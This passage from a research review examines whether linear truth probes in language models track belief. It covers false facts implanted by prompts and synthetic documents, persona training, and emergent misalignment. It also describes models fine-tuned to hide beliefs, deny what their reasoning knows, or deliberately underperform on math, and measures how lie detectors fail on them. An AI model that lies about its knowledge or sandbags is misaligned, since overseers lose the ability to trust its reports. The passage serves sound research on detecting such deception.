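|p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|

If a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone, 0.80 after a supporting premise and 0.74 after an unrelated one, the error is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. An error of 1 means the unrelated premise moved the score as far as the relevant one did. The table shows average scores and errors for science questions in Llama-2-7B. In the second-to-last column, random characters replace the premise.

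| Probe | Premises in training | No premise | Supporting premise | Contradicting premise | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference | No | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mean difference | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

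Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. But meaningless or unrelated text also moved the scores by at least half as much, so they depend on more than the evidence in the prompt.

Some prompts described the premise as incorrect, and a model could reasonably respond in two ways. If it trusts the prompt, it should treat the premise as false, and the premise's support should disappear or reverse. If it relies on its own judgement of the premise, the score should be the same whether the prompt describes the premise as correct or incorrect. On the science questions, the scores mostly followed the prompt. For the mean-difference probe trained without premises, the error was 0.20 when measured against trusting the prompt and 1.28 when measured against relying on the model's own judgement.

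The result was different for descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. With logistic regression trained on premises, hypotheses that followed from a description scored 0.90 on average when the prompt presented the description as correct and 0.81 when the prompt presented it as incorrect. The model couldn't check the description against the picture, so its own belief about the description can't explain the 0.81. The probe seems to have responded to the mention of a related scene, whether or not the prompt asserted it.

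Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the activations. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of asserted premises toward "false" along a probe's direction and scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Scores fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premises supported, and rose for hypotheses that the premises contradicted. A shift that simply carried over to later words would have lowered both, so the result is evidence that the model uses the direction. The effect is modest, and weaker still for logistic regression probes.

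*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) connects such tests to how models behave when challenged. It defines the stability of a belief P as the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold. A probe estimates this probability from sentences of the form "Given x, P." Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about cities and 0.71 for statements about medicines. Among beliefs with similar scores on their own, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject.

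The training labels give "Given x, P" the same truth value as P unless x is false, so a perfect probe would ignore every true x, even one relevant to P. Low stability therefore shows that other statements easily disturb the score, much like the errors for unrelated premises. It doesn't measure how well the model reasons from evidence. The link to behavior suggests that this disturbance isn't only noise in the probe.

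### False facts implanted by prompting and by training

A more direct way to separate belief from truth is to change what the model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. They implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. One was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. Another was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

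They then trained a truth probe on 200 labeled answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claim. The implant counted as successful only if the probe rated the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. The probe usually did so for both prompting and synthetic documents, except with the most blatant falsehoods. A probe trained on facts about the world therefore rated false claims as true when the model had been altered to accept them, which a probe for external truth would not do.

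However, claims implanted by training on documents lasted better than those implanted by prompting. When the researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted versions often dropped the claim, while the trained versions mostly kept it. The trained versions also maintained the claim better in a four-turn debate with another model. The probe had given similar results in both cases, so it did not distinguish a claim that the model would maintain when challenged from one that it had only adopted from the prompt.

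The prompt may have created a temporary belief, which the later instruction removed. Or the probe may have detected only that the context supported the claim. It may also have detected how likely the sentence was, since both the prompts and the documents should make the false sentence more probable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, labeled by actual truth, and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on the most plausible of those implanted through synthetic documents, including every claim about events after the model's original training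 data ended.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. Failing to find a difference is therefore more informative than finding one. If even a probe trained to separate a falsehood from real knowledge can't do so, the activations tested contain no usable linear sign of disbelief.

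### Role-play and deeper changes of character

Sturgeon and colleagues applied similar tests to models playing historical figures, using claims that are false today but that the character would have believed. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Besides prompting, they used three kinds of training:

- Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers given in character.
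- Character training first teaches the model a written description of the character's voice and outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.
- Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on one kind of harmful answer, here bad medical advice, makes a model harmful more broadly.

They rescaled the probe scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also presented each false claim as the model's own statement, then challenged the claim to see whether the model would defend it. In addition, they asked the model questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

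| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning made the model sound like the character but had little effect on the probe or on the model's commitment to the claims. When challenged, the model often retracted false claims while still speaking as the character. It defended 65% of the claims that were accepted in the character's time and are still true, so it was not giving in to every challenge.

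The other two rows show a deeper change, but they are not directly comparable because the probe result for emergent misalignment comes from falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities, rather than from outdated science. Character training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe score less than half as much. In Qwen 3 8B, the probe results were in the same order but the rises were smaller, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

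Within a persona, probe scores predicted which false claims the fine-tuned model would defend. The model's rate of defending them rose from about 7% for claims scoring one standard deviation below the average to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it links probe scores to behavior on individual statements, which a comparison of averages does not.

The small effect of role-play seems to conflict with *Believe It or Not*, where prompts alone reversed the probe's classification. The prompts' content may explain the difference. A persona prompt describes a character and leaves the model to infer the character's beliefs, while the prompts in *Believe It or Not* argued for one specific falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues rule out the statement's position in the conversation as an explanation, because their results barely changed when they scored it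 in the other position.

They also acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. As a partial answer, they found that the direction separating claims a character would endorse from those it would reject is almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe is not just detecting what the character would say. But the probe may still track likelihood, because training could make outdated or harmful claims more probable in general. A better control would compare claims to which the trained model assigns equal probability but which it defends to different degrees.

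### Models whose reasoning shows what they hide

A lie detector needs examples in which a model outputs statements that contradict its beliefs. Cooney and colleagues argue that many models trained to lie don't provide such examples. A model trained to output "the sky is green" might come to believe it, or might repeat the sentence automatically. In seven existing families of models trained to lie, they found little evidence of the beliefs the models were supposed to hide.

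They therefore fine-tuned 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. Each model has one of seven hidden behaviors. One, for example, assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it notes in its reasoning that it does and should deny it, then denies it in its answer. Other models deliberately do badly on math questions in English or invent academic citations.

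Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because training had included such reasoning, the models might merely have learned to write it. To check this, they tested the models on new tasks where the belief would matter but wasn't mentioned. Models trained to assume a gender acted on it in 60% of cases with the older version of Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Those that underperformed in math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

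The table compares the median results of three detectors on prompted lies and on these models. The last detector classifies the probabilities of the answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions posed after a reply.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest/dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
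| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of unrelated answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe and the unrelated questions had balanced accuracy close to chance. The AUROCs fell less, so the alarm thresholds caused part of the problem, and they had already inflated the instruction probe's published detection rate. Both methods still did badly when Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same hidden assumption about gender, so fine-tuning was not the main cause of their failure. But the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted versions, which suggests that fine-tuning did weaken its signal.

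Another model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That result is partly circular, because Cooney and colleagues had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. They note that the problem is more general, since researchers can't show that a model believes the opposite of what it says without already having detected the lie by some method. Such tests can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting. A probe could fail on these models and still detect other lies, or pass and miss the lies of a model whose reasoning reveals nothing.

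### A frozen probe across a conversation

Beliefs should also stay fairly stable while a conversation adds no evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of models. Tran tested for this stability in *Not One Belief* (October 2026), training a correctness probe on models' first answers to trivia questions. Tran then applied the same probe, without retraining it, as the user asked again, agreed, or proposed another answer.

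When Qwen2.5-7B was asked to answer again and kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on average on questions left out of the probe's training, even though the request added no information about the question. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. These last two changes are consistent with a probe that detects correctness, but the rise for wrong answers the model kept is not. Tran concludes that the score correlates with the persistence of an answer rather than its truth.

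Repeating an error could make a model more convinced of it, and a belief probe should then rise. But for the same answers, the probability that the model gave when asked whether its answer was true rose by only 0.012. Averaged over all 200 questions, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 after the repeated question, while the likelihood of its answer rose by 0.14. At most one of these measures can be tracking the model's belief, and the experiment doesn't show which.

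The result also depends on the model. On new questions, Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20. Qwen2-7B showed no clear rise, and the scores of Mistral-7B and Phi-4 fell. Tran did not change the activations, so the probe's direction may have no effect on whether a model keeps its answer.

### Which tests assume the belief they are meant to find

Role-play separates what a model believes from what it says only if the model keeps its usual beliefs while playing a part. The persona test of von Klinski and colleagues, which many earlier probes failed, assumes this by treating the assistant's answers as the model's beliefs. The behavioral results of Sturgeon and colleagues support the assumption for persona fine-tuning but not for character training. Their probe results can't independently support it, because it is disputed whether such probes detect belief. Tests on models with hidden beliefs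 assume instead that a model's written reasoning shows what it believes. The stricter probes in *Believe It or Not* are trained on labels that mark every implanted falsehood as false, so they can find a difference but can't show that it amounts to disbelief.

The test of the standard probe in the same study relies on fewer assumptions. The researchers know which claim they changed, the probe's labels don't cover that claim, and challenging the model shows how firmly it holds the claim. This test can distinguish what the model believes from what is true, and the probe passed for most of the claims. To distinguish belief from assertion, the test must also include claims that a model repeats from its prompt but drops when challenged. Standard probes often scored those claims as true.

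The tests with premises also don't require knowing in advance what the model believes. But a probe that detected only what the prompt asserts would pass many of them, because supporting statements would raise its scores and contradicting ones would lower them. A test is informative when the prompt rejects a premise that the model has independent reason to accept. The science questions come closest to this, and on them the scores mostly followed the prompt.
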